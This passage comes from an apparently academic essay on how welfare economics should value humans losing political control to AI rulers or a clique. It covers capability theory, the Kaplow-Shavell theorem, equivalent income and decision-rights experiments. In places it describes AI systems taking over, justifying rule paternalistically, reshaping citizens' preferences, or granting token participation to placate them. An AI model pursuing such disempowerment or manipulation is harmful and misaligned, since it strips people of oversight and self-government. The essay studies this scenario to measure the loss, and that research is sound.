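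More than 80 percent of participants preferred, at least once, the menu with more freedom even though its best hospital was no better than the other menu's. This happened in 48 percent of the cases where it could have, a more informative figure because each person had several chances. The results were similar across countries and suggest that many people value choice for its own sake. They don't show how much people value it, and choosing a hospital is very different from choosing a government. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to value choice in this way. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues that five conditions, each plausible if choice is good in itself, cannot all be true.

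### Capabilities in work on AI

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the capability approach into a test for AI systems. They write a person's freedom as

Q = {b : b = f(x; s, c) for some available x and f},

where b is a way of living, x the person's resources, c personal characteristics, s the state of society, and f a way of using the resources. To read novels, for example, a woman needs books, the ability to read, and a society that lets her into the library. A smaller set, Q*, contains only the ways of living that meet a minimum level of all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities.

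An AI system's effect on someone is permissible only if it meets two conditions. First, the person must still have at least one way of living above every minimum, which means Q* must not become empty. Second, for each of the best lives the person could have led, judged by their own considered values, a life at least as good must remain available.

In the test case x is ten times larger, but s has changed. If no available life includes the minimum of political control, Q* is empty and stays empty however large x becomes. The condition about best lives is easier to evade because London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed. An evaluator who used values that a clique had designed might find that nobody had lost anything. The condition on Q* would still fail because it does not depend on those values.

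However, the condition on Q* gives no early warning of gradual disempowerment. London and Heidari require Q* to be non-empty but not to stay large, so many small transfers of power could meet the condition before one took people below the minimum. People who live under a dictator today may already have an empty Q*. For them, London and Heidari require only that an AI system not reduce their basic capabilities further, and an AI system that took over from the dictator might meet that requirement.

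The model also cannot produce a value for κ, because London and Heidari chose not to put all parts of a life on a single scale. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) draws on Sen, Nussbaum, and Pattanaik and Xu to include autonomy rights in a person's welfare within a market model.

### Paternalism and being looked after

Telling contented people that they have lost something may seem paternalistic, though less so when the loss is a capability, which is an opportunity that nobody has to use. London and Heidari would not force someone who enjoys long working hours to take a holiday, as long as one is available. Citizens could likewise have the vote and not use it. But an active minority could use political power to make everyone's life worse, even if most people ignored it. An evaluator who scores the test case below its twin is still overruling the test case's citizens about what matters.

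AI rulers could defend their rule on paternalist grounds. London and Heidari describe someone who pulls a distracted friend off the wrong train. They think this is justified only if the helper knows what the friend would choose on reflection, the friend is missing some fact, there is no time to explain it, and the intervention does no more harm than good. A very capable AI system might often know what people would choose and which facts they were missing. But it could rarely claim that there was no time to explain, especially if it intended to rule permanently.

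The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen has an "athletic" image of people, in which they live well only by achieving things through their own choice and effort. People can also live well because others look after them, and those in the test case are an extreme example. Pettit (2001) thinks the criticism would be damaging if it were accurate, but defends Sen by linking capability to freedom from domination. On this reading, people need not earn everything they have, but they should not depend on somebody else's goodwill for it. The wealth in the test case then adds less to people's capabilities than it seems, because they could do nothing if the rulers took it back.

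### Data and weights

Foster calls measuring people's choices in practice the main challenge for the capability approach. Statistics usually record what people did, but a capability set also includes everything they could have done. The test case avoids most of this difficulty because it is defined as a society in which no human majority can change how things are run. Data would matter much more for a partly disempowered society, where officials still made decisions but mostly accepted an AI system's advice.

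Weights are a more serious problem. Suppose an evaluator rates ten capabilities from 0 to 1, one of which is political control. Every rating is 1 in the twin world, and the test case differs only in political control, which is rated 0. With a simple average, the test case scores 0.9, so κ is 10 percent. With a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ratings), it scores 0, so κ is 100 percent. If people kept a trace of control, the geometric mean would put κ at 37 percent for a rating of 0.01 and 21 percent for a rating of 0.1. The evaluator's formula therefore affects κ more than any fact about the test case does.

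Sen admitted in 1979 that combining capabilities into an index is a serious problem, and he expected the weights to depend partly on a society's conventions. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), he asks whether the approach needs a complete list of capabilities and prefers to leave such choices to public discussion. That is reasonable for a society that governs itself, but in the test case a clique could shape the conventions and the discussion until political control had a weight of zero. The index would then miss the loss of control, just as the satisfaction survey did. The weights would have to come from people who still have political power and know what they would give up to keep it.

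## Checking whether people's preferences already include the value of control

A welfarist can agree that the weight on political control should come from people who still have it, because a welfarist would set every weight that way. If utility means fulfilled preferences, it can depend on anything people want. If they want a say in how their society is run, they get less utility in the test case than in an otherwise identical world under human control. A score that ranks the two worlds equally therefore uses the wrong utility function. On this view, an economist should replace u(c) with a function of both consumption and control, and can still believe that only well-being matters.

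This reply also gives a way to weigh control, by how much people would give up to keep it, so an evaluator needs no separate weights for a list of capabilities. Someone who cares deeply about elections loses more in the test case than someone who has never voted, which seems right. And a planner cannot make everyone worse off for the sake of the planner's own strong political convictions.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

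*Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) formalizes this last point as a theorem. The Pareto principle holds that one state of the world is better than another if everyone prefers it. If a method scores states using something besides people's utilities, and the score is continuous in some ordinary good, so that a tiny change in the good never makes the score jump, then the method must sometimes rank one state above another that everyone prefers.

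The proof is short. Applied to control, it goes like this:

1. Suppose a planner gives control more weight than people's own preferences give it. There must then be two worlds that everyone finds equally good but that the planner ranks differently. Say everyone is indifferent between today's world and life under AI rulers with twice today's consumption, and the planner ranks today's world higher.
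2. Give everyone under the AI rulers one extra cent a year. Everyone now prefers that world to today's.
3. By continuity, a small enough sum barely changes the planner's score. If a cent is too much, a thousandth of a cent will do.
4. The planner therefore still chooses today's world, against the wishes of every person in it.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, give an even simpler argument for cases where everyone is in the same position. If a principle leads the planner to choose a policy that lowers total well-being, that policy must lower each person's well-being by the same amount. Rule by AI systems is close to such a case, but rule by a clique is not.

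The theorem applies to Sen's approach as well as to ordinary ideas of fairness. In a reply to critics, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) include among their targets the view that social decisions should focus on capabilities instead of utilities.

If people care about control, Jones's formula ignores something they want, so it is not welfarist even though economists call its output utility. Suppose everyone would rather live in a self-governing world with nine times today's consumption than in the test case, which has ten times. The formula would still rank the test case higher.

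### Answers to the theorem

Howard Chang, a law professor, accepts the proof but disputes its assumptions. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), he sees no reason why a small gain shared by everyone could not make social welfare jump. Kaplow and Shavell reply that the proof fails only if the tiniest gain in consumption outweighs any amount of unfairness, and that nobody who took fairness seriously would accept this. The theorem may not need continuity, the assumption that rules out such jumps. Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, calls that assumption problematic but derives the result from a different one, which prevents a method from magnifying small errors.

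Nussbaum sets an absolute minimum for political control, which a planner may not trade for any amount of money. A planner who follows this rule will overrule a unanimous preference for the money even more often than one who gives control a moderate weight.

Chang's better answer is to put the Pareto principle first and apply fairness only where people disagree. Everyone has a right to the fair outcome, and society can depart from it only if everyone waives that right. If even one person prefers the fair outcome, the Pareto principle doesn't require the unfair one. Among eight billion people, at least one will surely want humans to stay in control, so a planner could give control extra weight without overruling a unanimous preference.

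Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a change of a penny or two for one person could switch the whole basis of the decision. Chang replies that a policy that harms someone, even slightly, differs in kind from one that harms nobody. This is reasonable, but avoiding a formal contradiction with the Pareto principle is a low standard, and a planner who follows Chang's rule could still let one person's objection block something that everyone else wants.

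Sen rejects the Pareto principle, which requires always following unanimous preferences, as a universal rule. In 1970 he showed that respecting liberal rights, such as the right to read a book that others disapprove of, can lead to outcomes that everyone would prefer to avoid. Kaplow and Shavell would resolve this conflict by giving rights no independent weight, whereas Sen would allow exceptions to the Pareto principle, and neither choice follows from the mathematics alone.

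Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) raise a more technical objection in their comment on Kaplow and Shavell. The basic theorem covers one society with one fixed set of preferences. Social choice theorists usually use "welfarism" for a stronger claim, that the same rule for combining utilities applies whatever people's preferences are. Kaplow and Shavell agree that this claim needs further assumptions, which they find compelling, but say they did not set out to prove it. The objection matters here because when a clique redesigns what its citizens want, an evaluator has to compare worlds whose inhabitants have different preferences, and the basic theorem gives no method for doing that.

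For people whose preferences are their own, the theorem gives a good reason to weight control by how much they would give up for it. But it does not show that current models include that weight.

### What value-of-life data can show

Economists often estimate the value of a statistical life from how much more workers earn in jobs with a higher risk of death. An American roofer and an American office clerk face different risks, but they have the same political control because they have the same vote and the same courts. Economists can use the difference in their pay to estimate what they think a year of life is worth under American conditions, but not how much of that value comes from political control.

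A small extension of Jones's formula makes the problem clear. With γ = 2, write flow utility as

u = a + bG − 1/c,

where c is consumption relative to today's American average, and G is 1 if people have political control and 0 if they don't. The number b is the control term, the well-being that control adds to a year of life, and a is the constant that remains. Today c and G are both 1. The data put the value of a year of life at six times annual consumption, so a + b − 1 = 6 and a + b must equal 7. The data say nothing else about a or b.

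In the test case, c is 10 and G is 0, so a year scores a − 0.1. That comes to 6.9 if none of the 7 comes from control and 4.9 if 2 of it does, compared with 6 today. The same wages are consistent with either split, even though one puts the test case above today and the other puts it below.

The table extends this to Jones's rule for extinction risk. The last two columns give the largest risk a planner would accept to move immediately to the test case instead of keeping human control with 2 percent annual growth.

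| Control term (b) | Constant (a) | Today | Test case | Control share (κ) | Accepted risk, same mortality | Accepted risk, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 0% | 5.8% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 6 | 6.5 | 6% | None | 25% |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 4.9 | 29% | None | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2.9 | 58% | None | None |

If control accounts for just 0.4 of the 7, the planner would refuse the test case even if it carried no risk of extinction, unless it also made people live longer. Anyone who applies Jones's published cutoffs to a future without human control is implicitly using the top row. More or better wage studies of the same kind would measure the 7 more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it comes from control.

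Comparing people with different political rights could help in principle. If b is 2, someone with an average American income but no political control should value a year of life at four times annual consumption, instead of six. But countries without political rights usually also differ in income, health care and policing, so it would be hard to attribute a gap in the value of life to politics.

Wage data also miss some of what people value about control. A worker may care a great deal about her grandchildren living in a free country, but her death in an accident would not change whether they do, so this concern gives her no reason to demand higher pay for a dangerous job. Even the total of 7 therefore includes only what control contributes to her own life. Anyone using a desire theory that counts people's wishes about the world after their death would have to add the rest from other evidence.

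### Counting control twice

A modeller who decides that control is worth 2 might add 2 to Jones's formula and leave the constant at 7. Flow utility today would then be 8, which implies that a year of life is worth eight times annual consumption, or about $320,000. That contradicts the data used to set the constant. The modeller has counted the value of control once in the constant and again in the new term.

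Whether the mistake changes the planner's choice depends on the comparison. It raises today's score from 6 to 8 and the test case's from 4.9 to 6.9, so the gap stays at 1.1. If both futures have the same length and neither carries a risk of extinction, the planner chooses the same future as before.

The mistake does change the answer when lifespans or extinction risks differ. With half the mortality and the correct constant of 5, the planner accepts an extinction risk of 0.5 percent to reach the test case. With the constant left at 7, the planner accepts 7.6 percent, about fifteen times as much. Perhaps surprisingly, counting control twice makes a future without it look more attractive here, because the modeller has also overvalued every year lived without control, and the test case has more of those years.

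The remedy is to lower the constant by the amount of the new term, so that today's total still matches the data. If the data never included a concern, such as the worker's concern for her grandchildren, a modeller can add it without lowering the constant.

### Pricing control by equivalent income

To find the size of the control term, economists need to know what people would trade for control. Blanchet and Fleurbaey (2020), in *Building Indicators for Inclusive Growth and its Sustainability*, explain a general method for goods that have no market price. Someone in poor health might, by their own preferences, be just as well off in good health with a lower income. That lower income is the person's equivalent income, which expresses both their money and their health in dollars.

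Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, defines equivalent income M by the equation

u(M, z₀) = u(m, z),

where m is the person's actual income, z describes the non-market conditions of their life, and z₀ is a reference level of those conditions. In other words, M is actual income minus what the person would pay to move from z to z₀.

Here the non-market condition is control, and the reference is full human control. Someone in the test case consumes $400,000 a year. If the control term is 0, their equivalent income is also $400,000. It falls to $80,000 if the term is 0.4 and to $40,000, the same as an average American's consumption today, if the term is 0.9. If the term is 2, the person is as well off as someone in a self-governing society who lives on about $19,000.

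Fleurbaey suggests picking a reference level at which it seems reasonable to compare people by income alone. Good health meets this standard because we don't usually think we need to know how much two healthy people enjoy their health before comparing their incomes. Full political rights seem to meet it too.

If the reference is the absence of control, today's equivalent income can be undefined. With γ = 2 and a control term of 1 or more, no income under AI rule could make someone as well off as an average American is today. Fleurbaey mentions such cases, where people have something that "money can't buy", and suggests calling their equivalent income infinite. Perrier calls an autonomy right non-fungible when no amount of goods can exactly make up for a change in it. If the reference is full control, the same preferences give a finite equivalent income.

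Economists can estimate these trade-offs by observing what people do, asking what they would pay, or using satisfaction surveys, according to Blanchet and Fleurbaey. With surveys, they estimate how much income and the other factor each affect reported satisfaction, then use the ratio of those effects as the rate at which people would trade one for the other. This works only if whatever distorts people's answers is unrelated to the factors being studied. That assumption is risky for political control, because people under an unaccountable regime may be afraid to complain.

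A price estimated today also needs to be converted before it is applied to a much richer world. With a control term of 0.4, an average American without control would pay about $11,000 a year to get it. In the test case, the same control term is worth $320,000 a year, because an extra dollar adds much less to the welfare of people that rich. Subtracting only $11,000 from the test case's consumption would greatly understate the loss.

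### Contentment and equivalent income

Equivalent income avoids part of Sen's problem of adaptive preferences. Blanchet and Fleurbaey point out that a person's equivalent income depends on how she would trade money against health, so it does not rise just because she is cheerful, undemanding or used to her circumstances.

Fleurbaey argues that ignoring satisfaction can respect people's judgment better than relying on it. Suppose a grandmother and her grandson live under AI rule and agree on the relative importance of wealth and political power. She is richer, and both think she has the better life. But she is disappointed because she remembers voting, while he is content because he never expected a vote. A satisfaction survey would rank his life higher, even though both of them think hers is better.

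*Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* compares three welfare measures using Russian household surveys from 1995 to 2003, and finds that equivalent incomes, spending and reported satisfaction identify different groups as worst off.

When people value control differently, this method can rank someone who has more of everything below someone who has less. Suppose Ana and Ben both live under AI rule. Ana consumes $400,000 and has a control term of 2, while Ben consumes $100,000 and does not care about control. Her equivalent income is $19,000 and his is $100,000, so she could count as worse off even if she had slightly more influence over the rulers than he did. Fleurbaey shows that any measure that respects people's own trade-offs will sometimes produce such rankings, so an evaluator who finds them unacceptable has to overrule somebody's preferences.

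Ben's indifference raises his score, whereas the grandson's contentment did not raise his, because the grandson still wanted political power as much as his grandmother did. A ruler who wanted a good score would therefore need to get people such as Ana to think as Ben does.

### When rulers shape what people want

Ruan notes that AI systems can recommend, persuade and personalise while they respond to people's wants, and so can become very effective at satisfying wants they helped to create. People's choices are then no longer independent evidence of what is good for them.

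Perrier describes such influence as a "manipulation externality". An ordinary externality, such as pollution, harms people by their own standards, so economists can measure the harm by what people would pay to avoid it. Manipulation changes those standards. If a campaign made citizens indifferent to voting and they then lost the vote, they would pay nothing to get it back, and economists using the usual calculation would find no harm.

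Perrier treats a change of mind as benign if it comes from a person's own legitimate learning or from public information, or if it would not make the person prefer another available option to what they have. Manipulation covers changes that another agent brings about strategically and that no price, compensation or system of rights governs. By this standard, citizens who read the arguments and decide that AI systems govern better have learned something, but a clique that secretly adjusts what they read until they agree has manipulated them. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how much AI systems change what people want.

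An evaluator still has to decide which preferences to use. Perrier calls a rule for choosing them a "welfare selector" and requires it to depend on facts the public can verify. Perrier does not say which preferences the rule should select, but there are three obvious candidates.

One option is to use the preferences people had before the AI systems or the clique took over, since no later ruler can tamper with them. This suits people who lived through the change, but people born afterwards have no earlier preferences to use. A planner who judged every future century by the tastes of 2026 would also be imposing a kind of value lock-in, which is one of the harms the planner is meant to guard against.

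Using the preferences people have afterwards respects those who actually live in the test case, but it rewards manipulation. It also makes the score depend on how the formula is written. Suppose that people today get 5 + 2G − 1/c from a year of life, which is the same function as 7 − 2(1 − G) − 1/c. If a clique removes the desire for control and an economist therefore deletes the term containing G, the test case scores 4.9 in the first version and 6.9 in the second. The first version treats control as a source of well-being that citizens can no longer enjoy, while the second treats its absence as a frustration they no longer feel. Wage data from people who want control cannot show which is right. Equivalent income agrees with the second version, because citizens who would pay nothing for control have an equivalent income of $400,000.

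Fleurbaey thinks the relevant preferences are presumably the deeper ones that people would express with enough information and time to reflect. This is the most attractive option, but it can support either answer. People who learned how a clique had shaped them might want their power back. But people reflect using the values they already have, so citizens designed to love obedience might reflect at length and still endorse it. The rulers might also control the information people receive. Someone could at least check whether people can hear the case against the regime, learn how they came to support it, and change their minds without punishment. If they cannot, their approval is poor evidence of what they would want on reflection.

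The preferences of people alive today, who can still think about the question freely, are probably the best available evidence for the first generation or two. For later generations, an evaluator can calculate the score with and without the control term. Suppose the control term is 2, everyone keeps today's preferences for fifty years, and nobody wants control after that. Even if the later years score the full 6.9, the test case averages about 5.6 a year at a discount rate of 2 percent, still below today's 6. At a rate close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on people who never wanted control, and the average approaches 6.9.

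## Measuring what decision rights are worth in experiments

Economists can vary how much control people have in a laboratory experiment, which they can't do with wage data. They can give one person a decision right, the authority to make a choice, and see what that person will pay to keep it. But people usually want to decide because they expect a better result, which gives the decision right what economists call instrumental value. For example, a driver may refuse to hand over the wheel because she thinks she drives better. The intrinsic value is what she would still pay to drive if she knew that the journey would be just as fast and safe with someone else driving. An evaluator needs the intrinsic value because the test case holds comfort and lifespan fixed.

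### Putting a price on deciding

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measures how much people value decision rights for their own sake, in two stages. In the first, a principal and an agent each choose one of two projects. One project is better for the principal and the other for the agent, but both people would rather see either project succeed than fail. Each also chooses an effort level up to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. More effort costs more. Only the person who ends up with the decision right has their choices take effect and pays for the effort.

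The principal starts with the decision right, and the experimenters ask her for the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand it over. If the agent has chosen at least that much effort, he gets the right. Otherwise, she keeps it. He chooses without seeing her minimum, so she cannot use it to make him work harder. If she sets it too high, she risks keeping a decision she would rather have given away, and if she sets it too low, she risks losing one she wanted to keep. Her best answer is therefore the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the right and handing it over, however hard she expects him to work.

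*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020), a replication, includes a game in which success pays the principal 220 points with her own project and 190 with the agent's, failure pays 100, and an effort of E costs 0.01E². A principal who cares only about her average earnings would choose an effort of 60, which costs 36 points, and expect to earn 136. The agent's project also earns her 136 on average if he chooses an effort of 40, so she should require at least 40 before delegating. Suppose she requires 65 instead. Delegating at 65 would earn her 158.5 on average, so she is giving up 22.5 points to decide for herself.

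Real principals may also dislike risk or care what the agent earns, so average earnings alone don't show how much they value each option. In the second stage, the experimenters turn each principal's own choices into two lotteries, without telling her where they came from. In the example, the control lottery gives her a 60 percent chance of 184 points and otherwise pays 64. The delegation lottery gives her a 65 percent chance of 190 points and otherwise pays 100. Each lottery also pays another participant about what the agent would have received. She then states the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each lottery, called its certainty equivalent. A random draw decides whether she gets a sure payment or plays the lottery, under rules that make it best for her to answer honestly.

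Her requirement in the first stage implies that she found keeping and delegating equally good. If she now puts a lower value on the control lottery, something other than the payoffs must have made up the difference:

intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery − certainty equivalent of the control lottery.

In a 2013 working paper, Bartling, Fehr and Herz report that principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent more than the control lotteries on average. Most participants put a positive value on deciding. The result held in all ten versions of the game, and people who valued the right highly in one version tended to do so in others. The premium also grew with the stakes, so people were not just paying a small fixed sum for the pleasure of choosing.

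The value people placed on the decision right itself was also larger when the interests of principal and agent were more closely aligned. A conflict of interest gives the principal a reason to keep a decision, but the method excludes that reason because it values the outcomes separately. If the pattern carried over to politics, people would still value control even when their rulers wanted much the same things as they did.

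The percentage depends on what the points are compared with. In the example, 22.5 points is about 17 percent of the 136 points the principal expects to earn, 25 percent of the 90 points she gains if the agent's project succeeds, and 63 percent of the 36 points she can expect to gain over failure by deciding for herself. The first figure is lowest because the experimenters gave her 100 points even for failure. Applying the 17 percent figure to a different setting therefore requires deciding which quantity it is a percentage of.

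### Keeping control at a cost

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a simpler design. Each participant estimated the chance that she would answer one quiz question correctly and the chance that her partner would answer another correctly, without knowing that she would later choose which of the two answers to bet on. This separates a wish for control from overconfidence, because someone who overrates herself will also give a high estimate of her own chance.

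By their own estimates, participants would have earned most by betting on themselves in 56.4 percent of the choices, but they actually bet on themselves in 64.9 percent. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets to do this. The working paper of the same title (Owens, Grossman and Fackler 2012) puts the amount at between $0.62 and $1.19 on bets that paid $20. The most common amount was zero. Somewhat more than a quarter of participants paid to depend on themselves, and a few preferred to depend on their partner.

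The working paper gives two reasons why the true premium may be higher. First, participants chose with their own estimates in front of them, so choosing the worse bet meant openly contradicting those estimates. In a version without estimates, they bet on themselves more often, though this could reflect overconfidence as well as a preference for control. Second, the method of collecting the estimates may have hidden part of the premium. It rewarded participants with either a bet on an answer or a random lottery, so those who disliked leaving things to chance had a reason to overstate their own odds.

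Nobody in the quiz had authority over anyone else, and the partner did not know that another person's money depended on his answers. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) studies a relationship closer to that of ruler and subject. A principal and an agent look for good cards among 35 face-down cards. Each can pay for a better chance of learning what all the cards are worth, and whoever holds the decision right picks the card. In the version most favourable to delegation, the principal earns 40 points from her favourite card and 35 from the agent's. An agent in charge searches harder, so a principal who wanted only money would always give him the right.

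Principals delegated 42.7 percent of the time in this version, and 35.5 percent of the time in a second version where delegating should also have earned them more. Those who delegated earned 45 and 30 percent more, respectively, than those who did not. These gaps don't show how much principals would pay to keep control, because a principal who kept the right may not have known how much she was losing. But Fehr and colleagues had also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to work. By those estimates, 92 percent of the decisions to keep control in the first version, and 68 percent in the second, were worse than delegating and then searching sensibly. Even with practice, principals remained reluctant to delegate. In a 50-round version with a stronger incentive to delegate, they still kept control in more than 40 percent of cases during the second half.

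Principals who delegated and then learned what the cards were worth were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had learned nothing, although both earned the same when the agent picked his favourite. Seeing the agent pass over their own favourite seems to have mattered. Fehr and colleagues think regret explains much of this, because a principal who had kept the right to choose could have picked the better card. Such regret could affect a generation that voted to put AI systems in charge, but not their grandchildren, who would not have made that choice.

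### Freedom, power and interference

What people lose in the test case depends on who takes control, so it matters why people pay to decide. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2014) distinguishes three motives. A person has freedom if her own preferences determine what happens to her, and power if they determine what happens to someone else. She experiences interference if another person's preferences determine what happens to her.

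In Neri and Rommeswinkel's experiment, a player bids for the right to pick one of two cards. One card pays her, say, 75 points and the other 25. If she loses the auction, another player picks from a similar pair without knowing which card pays her more, so she has an equal chance of either payoff. The right is worth 25 points on average, and somewhat more to someone who dislikes risk. Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each player's attitude to risk with separate lottery questions and found that, even after accounting for it, players bid about 11 points more than the right was worth, or roughly 20 percent of the gap between the two cards.

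To find out why, they gave some players a right that involved no choice. The winner of this auction received a single card, which always paid her the higher amount. This gave her no freedom or power, but nobody else could affect her result. Players overbid by about as much as before and did not bid more when the right also let them determine the other player's earnings. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people value decision rights because they dislike interference. However, this analysis included only 22 bidders from the no-choice version, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that freedom accounts for a third of the overbidding.

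Ferreira and colleagues varied the agent and reached a different answer. They repeated Bartling's experiment in France and Japan with a human agent, a computer program, and a program that decided on behalf of a human who did nothing. The table shows which motives could operate in each version. Independence here means not being subject to another person's decision, and self-reliance means carrying out one's own decision.

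| Who decides if the principal delegates | Independence | Power | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program, with no human affected | No | No | Yes |
| A program acting for a passive human | No | Yes | Yes |

Participants in both countries put a significant value on keeping control, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. They paid to keep a program from making a decision, and the experiment detected no additional effect from the presence of another person. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that people's wish to carry out a decision they have already made may crowd out their wish for independence. In their experiment, principals chose a project and an effort level before they knew who would hold the decision right, whereas Neri and Rommeswinkel's players bid before they knew which card they wanted.

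The disagreement matters for the AI variant of the test case. If people mainly dislike interference from other people's preferences, they may mind a ruling clique more than AI systems, unless they come to think those systems have preferences of their own. If they mainly want self-reliance, it makes no difference to them who rules. But neither motive gives a voter in a large country a strong reason to value her vote for its own sake, since other people make almost all the laws she lives under. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that people who would pay extra to make their own choices would also pay extra for democracy.

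The evidence on power is mixed. *Preferences for power* (2020) reports that a substantial fraction of people accepted lower payoffs in exchange for power over others, even though that power brought them no other benefit. If people do value power for its own sake, a welfarist has to count the gain to members of a ruling clique, who get a great deal of power, as well as the loss to citizens who give up their small share.

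Ferreira and colleagues used a program that set its effort at random, so their results are also weak evidence of how people would respond to a machine that decides better than they do. In *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019) discuss a 2016 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they could, unless they could slightly influence the prediction. That work predates today's AI systems, and people may have become more willing to rely on them. If the finding still holds, though, AI rulers could satisfy much of the wish for control by letting citizens adjust minor details. A high premium might then reflect a wish to take part, which a regime can easily grant, rather than a wish to be able to remove the rulers.

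### Rights that people share

In all these experiments, one person holds the right alone. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2023) repeated Bartling's design and extended it to teams. Teams that reached their decisions smoothly valued the right much less than individuals did, often at an amount indistinguishable from zero. Teams that argued over their decisions valued it very highly. So even the sign of the premium for a shared right may depend on how the group decides, and multiplying an individual premium by the population would be a poor estimate of what a society would pay.

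In Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), participants played a game in which each did better by cheating but all did better if everyone cooperated. They voted on whether to adopt a rule that penalised cheating, and a computer then either followed the vote or ignored it and chose at random. Some groups therefore got the rule because they had voted for it, and others got the same rule from the computer. The rule produced more cooperation when it came from a vote, even after the experimenters allowed for differences between people who had voted for it and people who had not.

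This is good evidence that the source of a rule affects behaviour, but it does not measure intrinsic value, because the groups that chose their rule also got better results, which a consumption-based measure would count. The test case fixes consumption, so the gain from cooperation cannot add to the control share, κ. The gain is a reason to doubt that a society without votes would be as rich as the one in the test case.

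Procedural utility is economists' term for the benefit people get from how a decision is made, apart from what it produces. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer looked for it in Switzerland, where the cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law. Foreign residents have the same laws and public services as citizens, but most cannot vote. Frey and Stutzer reasoned that any better policies from direct democracy should help both groups, so if taking part also mattered, citizens should benefit more. They found that people in cantons with stronger democratic rights were more satisfied with their lives and that the difference was larger among citizens.

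The Swiss comparison is closer to the test case than any card game, because it concerns real political rights that people hold for years. Its one serious weakness is that referendums pull policy towards what voters want, and foreigners cannot vote in them. If the two groups want different things, citizens would benefit more from direct democracy even if they gained nothing from taking part itself. The foreigners' situation is also milder than that of people in the test case, since many could return to a country where they have a vote.

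### From a laboratory premium to the test case

Suppose an evaluator ignored these complications and took Bartling's figure to mean that 16.7 percent more consumption would compensate an average American today for losing political control. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, control would then be worth about 0.14 on a scale where a year of life today scores 6. The test case would score about 2 percent less than its twin under human control. An evaluator needs a κ above 13 percent to prefer today's world to the test case, so on this reading the evaluator would prefer the comfortable world without control by a wide margin.

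The calculation treats a premium on one choice as the price of every political choice for the rest of history. Several features of the experiments suggest that even 2 percent is too high. Participants' decisions determined the outcome, while one vote among 100 million almost never does. Participants were also protecting control over their own earnings, which resembles the private choices that people in the test case may keep. Keeping control also cost them little, and someone who gives up a dollar to bet on herself may not give up a tenth of her salary. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium grew with the stakes, but if their payoffs matched those in the replication, the largest were only about three times the smallest, and nobody could lose a livelihood.

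Other features of the experiments make the same figure too low, perhaps by a great deal. Participants gave up a decision for only a few minutes, and most of them could still vote in their home countries. Nobody lost the ability to take the decision back later, either for themselves or for their children. A participant who keeps control benefits mainly herself, whereas a society that keeps control preserves it for everyone, including people not yet born, and many people would presumably pay something for that. The experiments also leave out the value of standing as an equal, because losing an auction for a card does not put a participant under anyone's rule.

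These errors do not cancel in any predictable way. The true κ could be close to zero for someone who cares only about the effect of her own vote, and many times 2 percent for someone who cares about her grandchildren's freedom. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that many people will pay to decide even when deciding doesn't improve the outcome, and that others will pay nothing. If people's preferences count, this is enough to reject the assumption that κ must be zero for everyone.

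An experiment could get closer to the test case by letting groups govern themselves over many rounds and then offering them money to give up their votes. Some groups would give them up for one round and others for all the remaining rounds. The experimenters would keep the rules and earnings the same as under self-government. The difference between the two prices, adjusted for the number of rounds, would show whether people charge extra to give up their votes permanently. Even then, the loss would last only an afternoon. Surveys that ask people to trade democracy against income can describe much larger losses, though only hypothetical ones.

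## Adding political freedom to national welfare indices

Surveys of that kind can supply the weight for political freedom in a national welfare index. Whoever builds the index also needs data on how free each country is and a rule for combining freedom with income, health and education. The best-known measures leave politics out, which avoids these problems.

### What the leading measures omit

Some rich autocracies do worse on Jones and Klenow's measure than on GDP, for economic rather than political reasons. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, oil-rich countries do worse because their people consume little of the national income and share it unequally. A ruler could make up the difference by sharing out the oil money, without giving up any power.

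The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, has no political component either, yet politicians have treated a high ranking as proof that their country respects people's rights. In 1999 a UN committee found that the Canadian province of Ontario discriminated by funding Roman Catholic schools but not those of other faiths. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2000*, the province's premier responded by citing Canada's first place in the HDI, as if the index covered "how we treat minority religious groups". UNDP answered that the ranking did not guarantee good treatment of these groups.

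### The United Nations' two freedom indices

By then UNDP had tried to measure freedom and given up. The *Human Development Report 1991* introduced a human freedom index for 88 countries, using 40 criteria from Charles Humana's *World Human Rights Guide*. Humana had graded violations by severity, but UNDP reduced each criterion to yes or no and counted the yeses. Sweden and Denmark scored 38, the United States 33, Singapore 11, China 2 and Iraq 0. The data were from 1985, and UNDP acknowledged that 18 countries had since moved towards greater freedom.

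Because every criterion counted equally, multiparty elections were worth one point, the same as free legal aid. A country whose AI rulers abolished elections but met every other criterion would have scored 39, one more than Sweden.

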